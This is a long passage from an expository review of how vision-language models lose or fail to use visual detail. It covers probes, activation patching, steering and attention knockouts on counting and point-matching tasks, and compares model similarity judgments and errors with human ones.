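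None of these controls fully establishes whether the model had the distinction before the researchers looked for it. A successful probe shows that the visual features contain the information and that a simple rule can extract it. Testing whether the decoder has learned that rule, or an equivalent one, requires experiments on the decoder itself, such as tracing which of its parts contribute to a count.

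### Readable is not the same as humanlike

Even a perfect probe score doesn't establish that the encoder and people share a concept, because a probe can recover the correct label for each picture from a representation organized quite differently from a person's. For example, someone who understands what it means for two circles to touch can judge both wide and narrow gaps, up to the limits of eyesight, without learning each distance separately. The probe trained on wide gaps didn't generalize to narrow ones, so the encoder's features don't automatically group the two cases together.

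Chandhok and colleagues found another possible difference between how encoders and people represent objects. A probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder recognized objects in ordinary photographs 77.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the pictures into patches and shuffled them, which destroys an object's overall shape, accuracy fell only to 73.5%. When they reduced the pictures to outlines, which preserve the shape, it fell to 62.0%. They conclude that the models, unlike people, depend more on texture than on shape. However, outlines also remove color and background, so the larger drop may not be due entirely to the loss of texture. Even so, if a probe correctly labeled a dog in both the shuffled and outlined pictures, that would not show which of these features it relied on.

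### Untested skills and closed models

The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% apply to color, material and shape, and should not be extended to the errors that prompted this debate. Captions mention color far more often than orientation or exact counts, so training rewards encoders more for representing color. Veikherman and colleagues chose attributes visible on the object itself, whereas a count depends on several objects, and the direction a dog faces depends on how its parts are arranged. The probes for small counts and crossing lines suggest that many errors of those kinds are also utilization failures, but the October study provides no basis for estimating what percentage are.

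The probes also cover only open models, because probing requires access to internal vectors. Chandhok and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4V and Gemini for this reason, and the largest decoder they tested has 34 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra matches people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, but outside researchers can't tell whether OpenAI improved the encoder, taught the decoder to use it better, or both. They also can't tell which part causes its remaining counting errors.

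## Interventions that trace where visual detail is lost

A probe may detect which way a dog is facing from a decoder's vectors even if nothing later in the decoder uses that information. To learn whether an answer depends on an internal vector, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

Activation patching copies a model's internal vectors from one run into another. Suppose a model answers "left" for the dog photograph and "right" for its mirror image. We save the vectors from the run on the original photograph, then run the model on the mirror image and overwrite its vectors at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer switches to "left", the answer depends on something in those vectors. Repeating this at other layers and positions traces the path from the picture to the answer.

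Steering adds a chosen vector instead:

$$x' = x+\alpha d,$$

where $x$ is the model's own vector, $d$ is a direction (for example from "right" toward "left") and $\alpha$ is the strength. Researchers often take $d$ from the weights of a linear probe. They also use knockouts, which stop some tokens from drawing on others through attention.

A large change can push vectors outside the range the model normally produces, and the model's behavior then reveals little about how it usually works. A change can also have no effect because the same information reaches the answer by another path. Comparing each change with random changes of the same size helps with the first problem but not the second.

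### Counting stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide counting into telling objects apart, sensing how many there are, and mapping that quantity to a number word. They conclude that models fail at the mapping.

Most of their experiments use a tiny model that they trained from scratch, with two encoder layers and two decoder layers. Its task was to count the black stones on a Go board that also held white ones. They first trained the decoder to count up to 99 characters in text, then trained the whole model on boards with at most 49 black stones while continuing the text training. The finished model counted perfectly up to 99 in text and up to 49 on boards, but its accuracy was zero on boards with 50 or more black stones.

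A linear probe on the encoder's output classified each patch by whether it held a black stone, and the researchers added up the patches that did. The totals were almost exactly right up to 120 stones, although the probe's training had also stopped at 49. So the encoder still distinguished the stones on boards where the model couldn't count them. This doesn't show that the model had a total, because each stone filled exactly one patch and the researchers did the adding.

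A comparison task is better evidence that the model represented quantity. The model, again trained with at most 49 stones, had to judge whether the number of stones on a board matched the number of characters in a list. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 or more, it did no better than guessing. A rough estimate of quantity might be enough to score above 70%.

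Pang and colleagues hid one to five black stones from the model's attention. Hiding up to three lowered the model's count by exactly the number hidden nearly every time, and hiding five did so about three quarters of the time, so the count depended on those stones' visual tokens. However, they ran this intervention only on boards with at most 49 stones, which the model already counted perfectly. They argue for a failure in the mapping stage by ruling out the other two stages.

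The mapping is a plausible source of the errors in this model. The model writes numbers digit by digit, and its training never paired a board with a tens digit above 4. On fuller boards, its answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, or it gave no answer. Some of the 5s and 6s could be correct first digits with the second digit missing.

Pang and colleagues go further and argue that such models have separate number systems for pictures and text. Part of their evidence concerns attention heads, the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. In 73.58% of cases, the heads that mattered for counting stones did not overlap with those that mattered for counting characters. But this decoder has only four heads, so if each kind of counting depended on one head picked at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

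They also tested a full-sized open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its counting accuracy fell steeply after five stones and was close to zero by fifteen, though it counted characters much better. The probe's totals were off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and probes stayed above 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the decoder. The evidence for this model comes only from probes and error patterns, because they ran the knockouts only on the tiny model.

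### Steering toward the right count

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models with one to eight billion parameters, mainly using pictures of one to nine objects on a white background. The probes read only the decoder's vector for the last token of the question. The model itself has put together any count found there, whereas Pang and colleagues added up their totals from patches.

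Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 above 80%. Probes for the true count reached their best scores in earlier layers than probes for the model's eventual answer, which suggests that the right count is often available before the model determines its answer.

The researchers then steered the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. For each picture they used the direction from the number it had given, $\hat y$, to the correct number, $y$:

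$$d=\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert},\qquad x'=x+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}\,d,$$

where $w_y$ holds the probe's weights for the number $y$, and $n$ is the length of $x$. If $x$ has 900 coordinates, $\alpha=30$ adds a vector as long as $x$ itself. The researchers tried strengths from 5 to 65, so these were not gentle nudges.

Accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46% on pictures that mixed colors and shapes, and by six to eight points on two of the other three sets. Steering in random directions did not help, and it lowered accuracy at higher strengths. Steering too strongly in the probe's direction also lowered accuracy.

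The experiment shows that the probe's direction influences the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had the right count, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction. Steering from "five" toward "seven" might also make the model answer "seven" for a picture of three objects, which could be tested by steering toward wrong numbers. Even with the correct answer supplied, steering removed only about a quarter of the errors at best.

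A second method raised accuracy without changing any vectors. The researchers trained a detector on the model's vectors to flag likely errors, then told the model that each flagged answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 points across all the models and sets. The largest gain was 15.6 points, when InternVL2-4B rose from 34.6% to 50.2% on one set. Asking again after every answer, right or wrong, raised its accuracy on that set to 50.9%.

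### Two accounts of miscounting

Both groups find more information about quantity inside the models than in their answers, but they disagree about how far through the model that information gets. Pang and colleagues argue that the model has no working link from a visual quantity to its number word. El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that the count reaches the last vector before the answer, but that the answer depends on a different direction in that vector.

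The number ranges explain some of the disagreement. The tiny model was not trained on boards with more than 49 stones, so a missing link is a natural explanation for its failures. The training data for InternVL and Qwen must have paired the numbers one to nine with pictures very often, so a link that exists but works unreliably fits those models better.

The evidence that the true count and the model's answer are encoded in different directions is not strong, though. El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the weights of a probe for the true count with those of a probe for the model's answer. The nonlinear probes' weights had almost no similarity, but two nonlinear probes can have quite different weights even when they solve the same task. The weights of the simpler linear probes were more similar.

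The two studies also suggest different limits for the Qwen3-VL family. The 32-billion-parameter version began to fail at about six stones. The 8-billion version counted correctly in 90.6% of El-Shangiti and colleagues' pictures of identical objects, so it must have been right on at least 78% of those with six to nine objects. The limit is therefore not a fixed number of objects. Counting black stones among white ones may be harder because the model has to pick out the right stones first. In that case, some of the larger model's errors could arise before it has a total to put into words, even though the encoder distinguishes the two colors.

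### Finding the same point in two pictures

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied matching tasks like those of Shahgir and colleagues, in which a model must match a marked point in one picture to one of four options in another. Open models encode each picture separately, so only the decoder can compare them. The decoder does this mainly through attention from the second picture's tokens to the first's.

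The main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B on three kinds of match: exact copies of drawn shapes, the same point in two views of one scene, and the same part on two different objects, such as the ears of two cats. Zhang found that where the models fail depends on the kind of match.

With exact copies of squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, while a probe on the vector just before the answer was right 64% of the time. The gap was about as large for shapes with names. Zhang then removed the probe's directions from that vector or amplified them up to fourfold, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Steering toward another option in the probe's direction changed no more answers than random steering did. The probe decoded a comparison the model had made, but the model's answer did not depend on it, at least not through those directions.

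As a check, Zhang also added directions that directly favor another letter. Even these changed only about 3% to 4% of answers on the squiggles, so the layer did not respond strongly to any edit of this kind, which limits what the null result can show.

When the parts belonged to different objects, the probe at that position scored 43.3%, no better than Qwen3-VL-8B's own answers at 43.8%. But a readout that compared the visual tokens at the marked points scored 16 points higher than the probe, so the decoder held useful information about the match that did not reach the answer.

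### Heads that compare pictures

Zhang next used the drawn shapes to look for the attention heads that carry out the comparison, and selected 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. To test them, Zhang spread their attention evenly over the first picture while keeping the total attention on that picture the same. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 17 points on squiggles and 32 on views of one scene. Doing the same to other sets of heads never lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. On parts of different objects, changing the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the model hardly used them for that task.

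Keeping the total attention the same was important. Blocking the attention completely also lowered accuracy on squiggles by 17 points, but it pushed the vectors for about half the questions outside their normal range of lengths. Accuracy on the remaining questions fell by only 3 points. When the attention was spread evenly, the vectors for nearly all questions stayed in the normal range, and accuracy on those questions still fell by 18 points.

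Zhang then trained only the query and key weights of these heads, about 0.02% of the model, on 2,000 examples of matching parts of different objects. Other versions trained random heads in the same layers, or a similar number of weights spread over all layers. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | Weights trained | Parts of different objects | Views of one scene | Squiggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 43.0 | 78.2 | 41.4 |
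| | Comparison heads | 71.2 | 93.4 | 55.1 |
| | Random heads | 67.7 | 89.9 | 45.1 |
| | All layers | 79.2 | 95.3 | 40.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | None | 35.4 | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| | Comparison heads | 60.5 | 83.7 | 36.6 |
| | Random heads | 58.4 | 82.9 | 47.4 |
| | All layers | 72.8 | 94.1 | 49.2 |

The repair also improved results on views of one scene, which were not in the training data, and on similar questions from BLINK. On BLINK's questions about object parts, however, InternVL3.5-8B gained only 5.8 points, which could be chance. The repair lowered the same model's score on squiggles by 16 points.

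Training the selected heads raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on object parts by 28 points, while training random other heads in the same layers raised it by about 25. The choice of heads mattered, but much less than training on the task.

### A route the model did not normally use

Using activation patching, Zhang copied only the attention patterns of the comparison heads from the model trained in all layers into the untrained model. This recovered 35% to 51% of the improvement on object parts in Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the training run, and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B. Patterns from random heads recovered at most 7%. Training all layers had thus changed how these particular heads compare pictures.

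The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Putting the original patterns back into the trained model removed only 13% to 17% of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement and 2% to 5% of InternVL3.5-8B's, so the trained models evidently had other ways to reach the answer.

The untrained model hardly used these heads to match parts of different objects, so the repair seems to have opened a route that the model did not normally use. It cannot have simply fixed a broken step in the model's usual method. Zhang cites earlier work showing that patching can also activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs. A successful repair is good evidence that the visual tokens contained enough information, but much weaker evidence about why the original model got the answer wrong.

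### When the decoder makes up for weak features

In counting and matching, the decoder fails to use visual information that it has. Takishita and colleagues found that it can also do the opposite and make up for weak visual features. They used 567 photographs of animals and people with 2,840 labelled parts, such as a cat's ear. For the visual tokens covering the ear, they used the logit lens to find the rank $r$ of the word "ear" in a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, and computed

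$$s=1-\frac{\log r}{\log |V|}.$$

In a vocabulary of 32,000 words, a word ranked third scores about 0.89 and one ranked eighth scores 0.80. The researchers kept the highest patch score for each part. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model's average scores ranged from 0.82 for parts of people to 0.92 for parts of cows.

They then blocked attention between the part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it in the decoder alone made little difference, so CLIP's features already identified most parts. Blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder caused a large drop in scores. Blocking it only in the encoder caused a much smaller drop, most clearly in the larger LLaVA-1.5. Its decoder could identify an ear even though the encoder had processed it without any information about the cat around it.

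When Takishita and colleagues blocked the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, the larger LLaVA-1.5 did as well as usual. It did worse with the last 12 blocked, and worse again with the last 18. Blocking all 24 made almost no further difference, so the lasting damage seems to come from blocking the middle layers. The researchers instead conclude that the first six layers extract something that the decoder cannot recover.

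### Combined evidence or added expectation?

The decoder could have identified the ear by combining visual evidence or by relying on prior knowledge of what cats have. When attention is blocked in the encoder, the ear's tokens still represent its fur and outline, and other tokens still represent the rest of the cat, so the decoder can combine them. When the decoder was also prevented from using the rest of the picture, the scores collapsed, so it needed evidence from there.

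Expectation probably helped too. Once the decoder has recognized a cat, "ear", "tail" and "paw" all become more likely, whichever part the tokens correspond to. The score doesn't penalize this, because it measures only how high the correct word ranks, not whether "ear" ranks higher at the ear than at the tail. Takishita and colleagues discarded photographs in which the model still named the animal after they had covered it. This excludes cases where the model could infer a cow from the meadow around it, but the model could still infer a tail once it had recognized the cow.

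Like the blue banana, a cat with a horn in place of one ear would distinguish between the two explanations, because expectation would favor the wrong word. The answers about five-legged animals suggest that expectation often overrides what the image shows, but those experiments tested final answers, not the vectors for a particular spot in the image.

### Visual information inside the decoder

Liu and colleagues measured how visual information changes on its way through the decoder of LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They examined the value vectors of the visual tokens, which contain what later words retrieve through attention. Here are four of their six tasks, with higher scores better:

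| Task | Vectors entering the decoder | Best value vectors in the decoder | Original SigLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline objects of a named category | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outline the object that a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match parts of different objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The decoder improved on its input in all six tasks, though choosing the best vectors from every head and layer somewhat inflates its results. The original SigLIP also did better than the decoder's input on all six. Some detail was therefore lost either in the encoder's further training with the decoder or in the projector, although one might expect such training to make an encoder keep more detail.

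Text placed before the picture can also change these visual vectors. For night-time highway scenes, a correct description of the setting raised the score for outlining objects from 63.4 to 68.2, while a wrong description lowered it to 62.1. In the other tests, a correct description added less than one point. The picture usually comes before the question, and in that order the question cannot change the vectors.

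Some of the visual information in the decoder is harmful. Liu and colleagues found visual tokens whose keys were nearly the same for every picture. When they blocked the text from attending to these tokens in the last ten layers, the model's score rose from 78.1 to 81.2 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Doing the same in early layers made the model considerably worse.

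Liu and colleagues also compared the value vectors with the model's answers on the same questions. When asked which of two pictures matched the art style of a third, the model was wrong 46.2% of the time. The value vectors gave the right choice in 72% of those cases, or 33.3% of all questions. They count all of these as cases where the model failed to use information it had, but guessing would have been right in half of the cases the model got wrong.

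### Attention to the right part of the picture

*Seeing but Not Believing*, by Zhining Liu and colleagues, tests whether a decoder might also fail because it draws on the wrong part of the picture. The researchers used pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers, the decoder attended more to that region than to the rest of the picture, even when its answer was wrong.

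Many errors are therefore unlikely to come from attending to the wrong part of the image. But attention shows only where the decoder takes information from, not what information it gets. A model could attend to a label throughout and still misread it, so attention can't establish the "seeing" in the paper's title.

Their remedy uses the model's own attention. Using about 100 examples with marked regions, they select the 10% of layers whose attention best matches those regions. For a new question, they average those layers' attention, smooth it, and use it to highlight part of the picture before running the model again. The gains in accuracy show that better use of the picture was possible. However, the gains don't show that the original failure was in the decoder, because the encoder also receives the highlighted picture and may encode that region better, much as it would after cropping.

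These studies steered and patched models with at most eight billion parameters, and much of their material was drawn shapes or simple pictures. None intervened on which way something faces. A photograph and its mirror image would suit activation patching well because they differ in little except direction. The experiment needs only an open model that usually identifies the direction correctly in both.

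## Comparisons with human similarity judgments and human errors

Most of the tests so far concern details that models get wrong. The strongest evidence that models and people share concepts is that they often agree when asked which things are alike. The models' failures could also be defended as humanlike, since people make some of the same mistakes.

### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether the person groups two objects together depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as foods if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if the third is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

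The largest collection of such choices contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects, covering about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on the same triplets. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a vision-language model, received the photographs.

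To find out what the choices depended on, the researchers used a method that gives each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative and most close to zero. The probability that objects $i$ and $j$ form the matching pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is then

$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose the first number stands for food and the second for drink. Tomato is $(1,0)$, milk and wine are both $(1,1)$, and table is $(0,0)$. When the three items are tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a 58% chance of being the pair. If wine replaces table, milk and wine have that 58% chance instead. The method adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

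Du and colleagues kept 66 numbers, or dimensions, for each model, because an earlier analysis of the human choices had found 66. People could give most of them a simple label, such as "animal-related", "food-related" or "electronics". Here is how the three sets compare:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini Pro Vision (images) | People (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices by the same respondent type predicted correctly (%) | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
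| Best possible prediction, given inconsistent answers (%) | 65.1 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories (%) | 83.4 | 78.3 | 87.1 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The fourth row measures agreement with people, while the first two measure how well the dimensions summarize each system's own choices. A correlation of 0.4 means that two dimensions share only 16% of their variation, but nobody specified the dimensions for either model, and most of Gemini's have a recognizable human counterpart. Both models' overall pattern of similarities between objects was also closer to people's than that of models trained only on images.

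The dimensions that only people had were mostly visual, including red, white, black, tubular and spherical. Gemini had some dimensions for shape and texture, but none for particular colors. Gemini could surely name the color of a fire engine, so the missing color dimensions probably mean only that color rarely decided its choices.

### The match with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. For each dimension, they fitted a model to predict a new photograph's value on that dimension, then checked whether photographs with similar values produced similar activity in each small region of the brain. Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as the human ones on this measure, and ChatGPT-3.5's about 60%. The match was closest in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places.

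ChatGPT-3.5 received no photographs, so any visual information in its result must come from the fitted models that rated the photographs. The finding is good evidence that the categories people and models use also organize activity in these regions. It is weaker evidence about what Gemini's vision encoder represents, because the comparison used ratings derived from Gemini's choices rather than its internal vectors.

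### Answers more humanlike than the visual features

One of Du and colleagues' smaller experiments bears directly on whether the language decoder supplies the humanlike structure. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, triplets drawn from 48 typical objects. They built one table of similarities from its answers and another from the cosine similarities between its vision encoder's vectors. The table from the answers correlated at 0.70 with the table from human judgments, while the table from the vectors correlated at 0.42. The model's two tables correlated at only 0.38 with each other.

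A natural explanation is that the encoder provides enough to recognize a hammer, and the decoder then adds what it learned about hammers from text, such as that people keep them with saws. However, plain cosine similarities understate what an encoder contains, as they did for CLIP on photographs of cats and dogs, so the gap of 0.28 probably exaggerates the decoder's contribution.

If this explanation is right, the model's similarity judgments agree with people's because it has knowledge about the objects it has recognized. People also use more than what is visible when they group a hammer with a saw, so the decoder is not creating a false appearance of humanlike judgment. But a model could have all of that knowledge even if its visual features lacked finer distinctions.

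### A language model with no pictures

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well similarity between objects could be derived from LLaMA3-70B, which learned only from text and cannot process images. They gave it a few dozen definitions with the matching words, then a new definition, and took the model's internal vector for the concept that definition described. In each triplet of objects, they paired the two with the most similar vectors and counted the third as the odd one out.

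This method predicted 52.4% of the choices people made from photographs. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67%, so the text-only model got a little over halfway from guessing to the limit. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, predicted 43.5%.

The human choices may depend partly on language or general knowledge. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) notes that the photographs show common objects that most participants could presumably name. Someone who recognizes a stapler will probably judge it as a stapler, without paying much attention to its angle or lighting.

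Text is a weaker source for what people learn through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's and found that the two matched poorly on sensory and motor features. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reported that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, and linked the improvement to GPT-4's additional training on images. This fits the missing color dimensions in Du and colleagues' models, and suggests that images add information that text leaves out.

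### Why these triplets can't test the dog's direction

In a triplet of a dog, a hammer and an apple, mirroring the photograph of the dog would almost certainly not change which object a person or a model picks. The analysis also gives the dog one list of 66 numbers, with no separate list for its mirror image.

Adding the mirror image to the collection wouldn't help much. In a triplet of the dog, its mirror image and a hammer, the hammer is the odd one out for any system that recognizes dogs. A useful triplet would contain three photographs that differ only in which way the dog faces, with two facing left and one facing right. Such triplets hardly ever occur when images are drawn at random from a varied collection. The odd-one-out results therefore support "same concepts" in the sense that concerns similarity structure, but they don't test the demanding sense for the details that models get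 wrong.

### Do capable models converge?

A more general argument is that models will come to share human concepts because models and humans learn about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as vision models and language models get larger, they rank the distances between items more similarly. They propose that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

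The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had already proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many different kinds of mind would learn certain summaries of the world, such as "dog" or "tree", because these carry most of the information that is relevant far away. In his writing on "alignment by default", he considers whether a system trained only to predict the world would learn a concept close to human values in the same way. Evidence that very different models converge on similar concepts would make the general hypothesis more plausible, although human values are a much harder case than concepts like "dog".

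There is good evidence for some convergence. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey studies of brains, images, sounds and text. In one study, researchers matched pictures in ten categories to the right words with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They used no paired examples, only the similarities within a vision model and within a language model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but adds that results vary with the measure of similarity and that researchers disagree on what the models are converging to.

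The choice of measure can matter a great deal. A common one, CKA, compares the similarities that two models assign to the same inputs. Suppose two models give $n$ inputs completely random vectors with $p$ coordinates. The uncorrected score is still about

$$\frac{p}{p+n},$$

which is 0.8 for 1,000 inputs and 4,000 coordinates, although the models have nothing in common. Larger models tend to have longer vectors, so their scores can rise for this reason alone. Not every measure has this flaw, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, makes a similar point about chance correlations. Citing *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it argues that part of the reported convergence may be spurious.

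*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, and the paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data. The result is a good reason to report untrained models as a baseline, but it does not establish the paper's conclusion, because training could remove the initial similarity and replace some of it with learned similarity.

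Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but deny that it must be a fundamental structure of reality. It could instead arise because people produced all the data, under human conditions on Earth. This objection matters less for comparing models with people, since a concept that a model learned from human writing can still be one it shares with us. But it does matter for predictions, because if models converge by learning from the same human data, they may also converge on its omissions. Models trained on captions that rarely mention which way a dog is facing could have very similar representations of dogs but all represent the direction poorly.

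### Human concepts across different tasks

People use the same concept of a tortoise for many tasks, such as listing its features and comparing it with other animals. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' concepts are as stable across tasks. They estimated the similarities among 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools in three ways, using names without pictures. Belgian students had listed features in Dutch, 18 American workers made triplet judgments in English, and 10 others rated the similarity of pairs on a seven-point scale.

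Each task gives a map of the 30 concepts. The researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the other map's variation it captured. For people, the figures were 96% for features and triplets, 84% for features and ratings, and 72% for triplets and ratings. The maps agreed this closely even though the tasks involved different people and two languages.

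GPT-3's maps agreed with one another less than the human maps did. The maps from its feature lists and triplet judgments agreed at 72%, the same as the lowest human figure, but the map from its ratings captured less than half of the variation in either, and only 14% to 51% of the variation in the human maps. Most of the incoherence therefore came from the rating task, and GPT-3 may have been bad at putting similarity on a numerical scale. The human figures make agreement look stronger than it is, because a map that only separated animals from tools would already capture much of the variation.

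Two years later, some of the same researchers tested 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked each model for 35,000 triplet judgments about 128 objects and fitted the resulting map to the human one. The score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared distance left after fitting}}{\text{total variation in the human map}}.$$

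Instruction tuning was the best predictor of how well a model matched people, adding about 0.13 to the score after the researchers controlled for other differences between models. Some of GPT-3's inconsistency may therefore have come from difficulty with the tasks rather than unstable concepts. However, Studdiford and colleagues used only the triplet task, so they didn't test whether the newer models are coherent across tasks. Some inconsistency seems to have remained, at least in 2024, since some vision-language models described a detail correctly and then got a yes/no question about it wrong.

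The 77 models also allow a partial test of whether models converge on a representation of reality that human brains share. If they do, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues, larger models and models trained on several kinds of data should match brains better. Studdiford and colleagues compared models with human judgments instead of brain activity. Larger models matched people better (a correlation of 0.45), but size made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors. Training on images made no difference before this adjustment and lowered the score by 0.10 after it. That estimate is only about twice its standard error and comes from few models, and the questions were all in words, so image training had little chance to help.

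The score is hard to treat as a measure of general ability because several open models matched people better than the much more capable GPT-5.4 did, and FastText's fixed word vectors also scored high.

### Errors that resemble a hurried glance

People make many of the mistakes that benchmarks count against models. Adults often miscount objects they see only at a glance, children learning to read confuse "b" with "d", and adults often miss a large change between two pictures if a brief blank separates them. Adults score above 90% on most of the benchmarks described earlier, but they usually have as long as they need to answer.

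Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that models fail on the same kinds of tasks as hurried people, and for a related reason. A system that represents "red", "green", "square" and "circle" separately has to keep track of which color goes with which shape, which is called the binding problem. People solve it by attending to one object at a time. When they don't have time to do that, they sometimes report a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

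The researchers tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a classic search task. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right, with up to 50 other objects in the picture. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that only the combination of color and shape identified it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. People show the same contrast. They find the green circle equally fast however many red ones surround it, but take longer to find the green L as the number of letters grows, and make more mistakes if they have to hurry.

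Counting followed a similar pattern. The models were very accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six on. People can reliably judge four to six objects without counting them one by one. Models also did better when every object had its own color and shape. In a third test, the models had to list the objects in a scene, and they made more errors when the objects shared features that could be mixed up. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X.

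Campbell and colleagues infer from these errors that the models represent color and shape separately and combine them, because a system with a separate unit for every combination, such as "green triangle", would have no parts to mix up. If so, some of the models' failures are evidence for humanlike concepts. But the inference is not secure, because a decoder could also swap colors while reading out features that the encoder had combined correctly.

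The study took the human limits from earlier research and did not test people on its own pictures. It therefore compares the general shape of the results, such as a drop after five objects, but not whether people and models make errors on the same pictures.

### Tasks on which people slow down

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested people and vision-language models on the same kinds of picture and timed the people. They propose that models lack a way to examine an image step by step. If so, models should do worst on the pictures that take people longest.

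In one task, five of six geometric drawings followed a rule, such as two lines being parallel. Across 37 rules, the four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL) were less accurate where people were slower, with a correlation of $-0.73$. In another task, people and models judged whether a rotated letter was the same as a reference letter or its mirror image. As the angle increased, people took longer and made somewhat more mistakes. The models' accuracy fell much more steeply, especially beyond 75 degrees.

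The counting task used one to eight shapes, either separate or overlapping. Overlap slowed people down and slightly reduced their accuracy, but it sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Giving each overlapping shape its own color helped the models considerably but did not clearly help people.

Correlations with human speed can't by themselves show why models fail. Difficult pictures take people longer for many reasons, and models may get them wrong for other reasons. People's and models' accuracy on the geometric rules also correlated at 0.75, as expected if some rules were just harder to see. The correlation for rotated letters was stronger ($-0.88$), but it apparently comes from only ten angles, and any two quantities that change steadily with the angle will correlate strongly.

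Budny and colleagues' interventions are more informative. Training models to reason in words raised accuracy to 99.7% on separate shapes with different colors, which a model can list by color, but did not significantly improve accuracy on overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate images, did almost perfectly on the letters and perfectly on the separate shapes, but the tools did not help with overlapping shapes. So step-by-step processing helped when the model could name each object or isolate it with a tool. These results fit the later difficulties with tangled ropes, where naming and cropping are of little use.

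### Similar errors and similar mechanisms

A person who only glimpses a picture can't look at it again. Most of the errors people make this way disappear when they are given more time. A vision-language model keeps the visual tokens available for its whole answer, so its errors can't come from a lack of viewing time in the same sense, and more reasoning has often done little to reduce them.

Binding errors may also arise at different stages in people and models. People make them when they don't have time to attend to each object and combine its features. CLIP's image embeddings retain much of the information about which color belongs to which object, so models built on CLIP can make the same errors after their encoder has combined the features. Models and people may also differ in how they use color to count. Campbell and colleagues attribute the effect of color to reduced interference between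 objects, but Budny and colleagues found that color helped models and not people, which suggests that models use color names to keep track of what they have counted.

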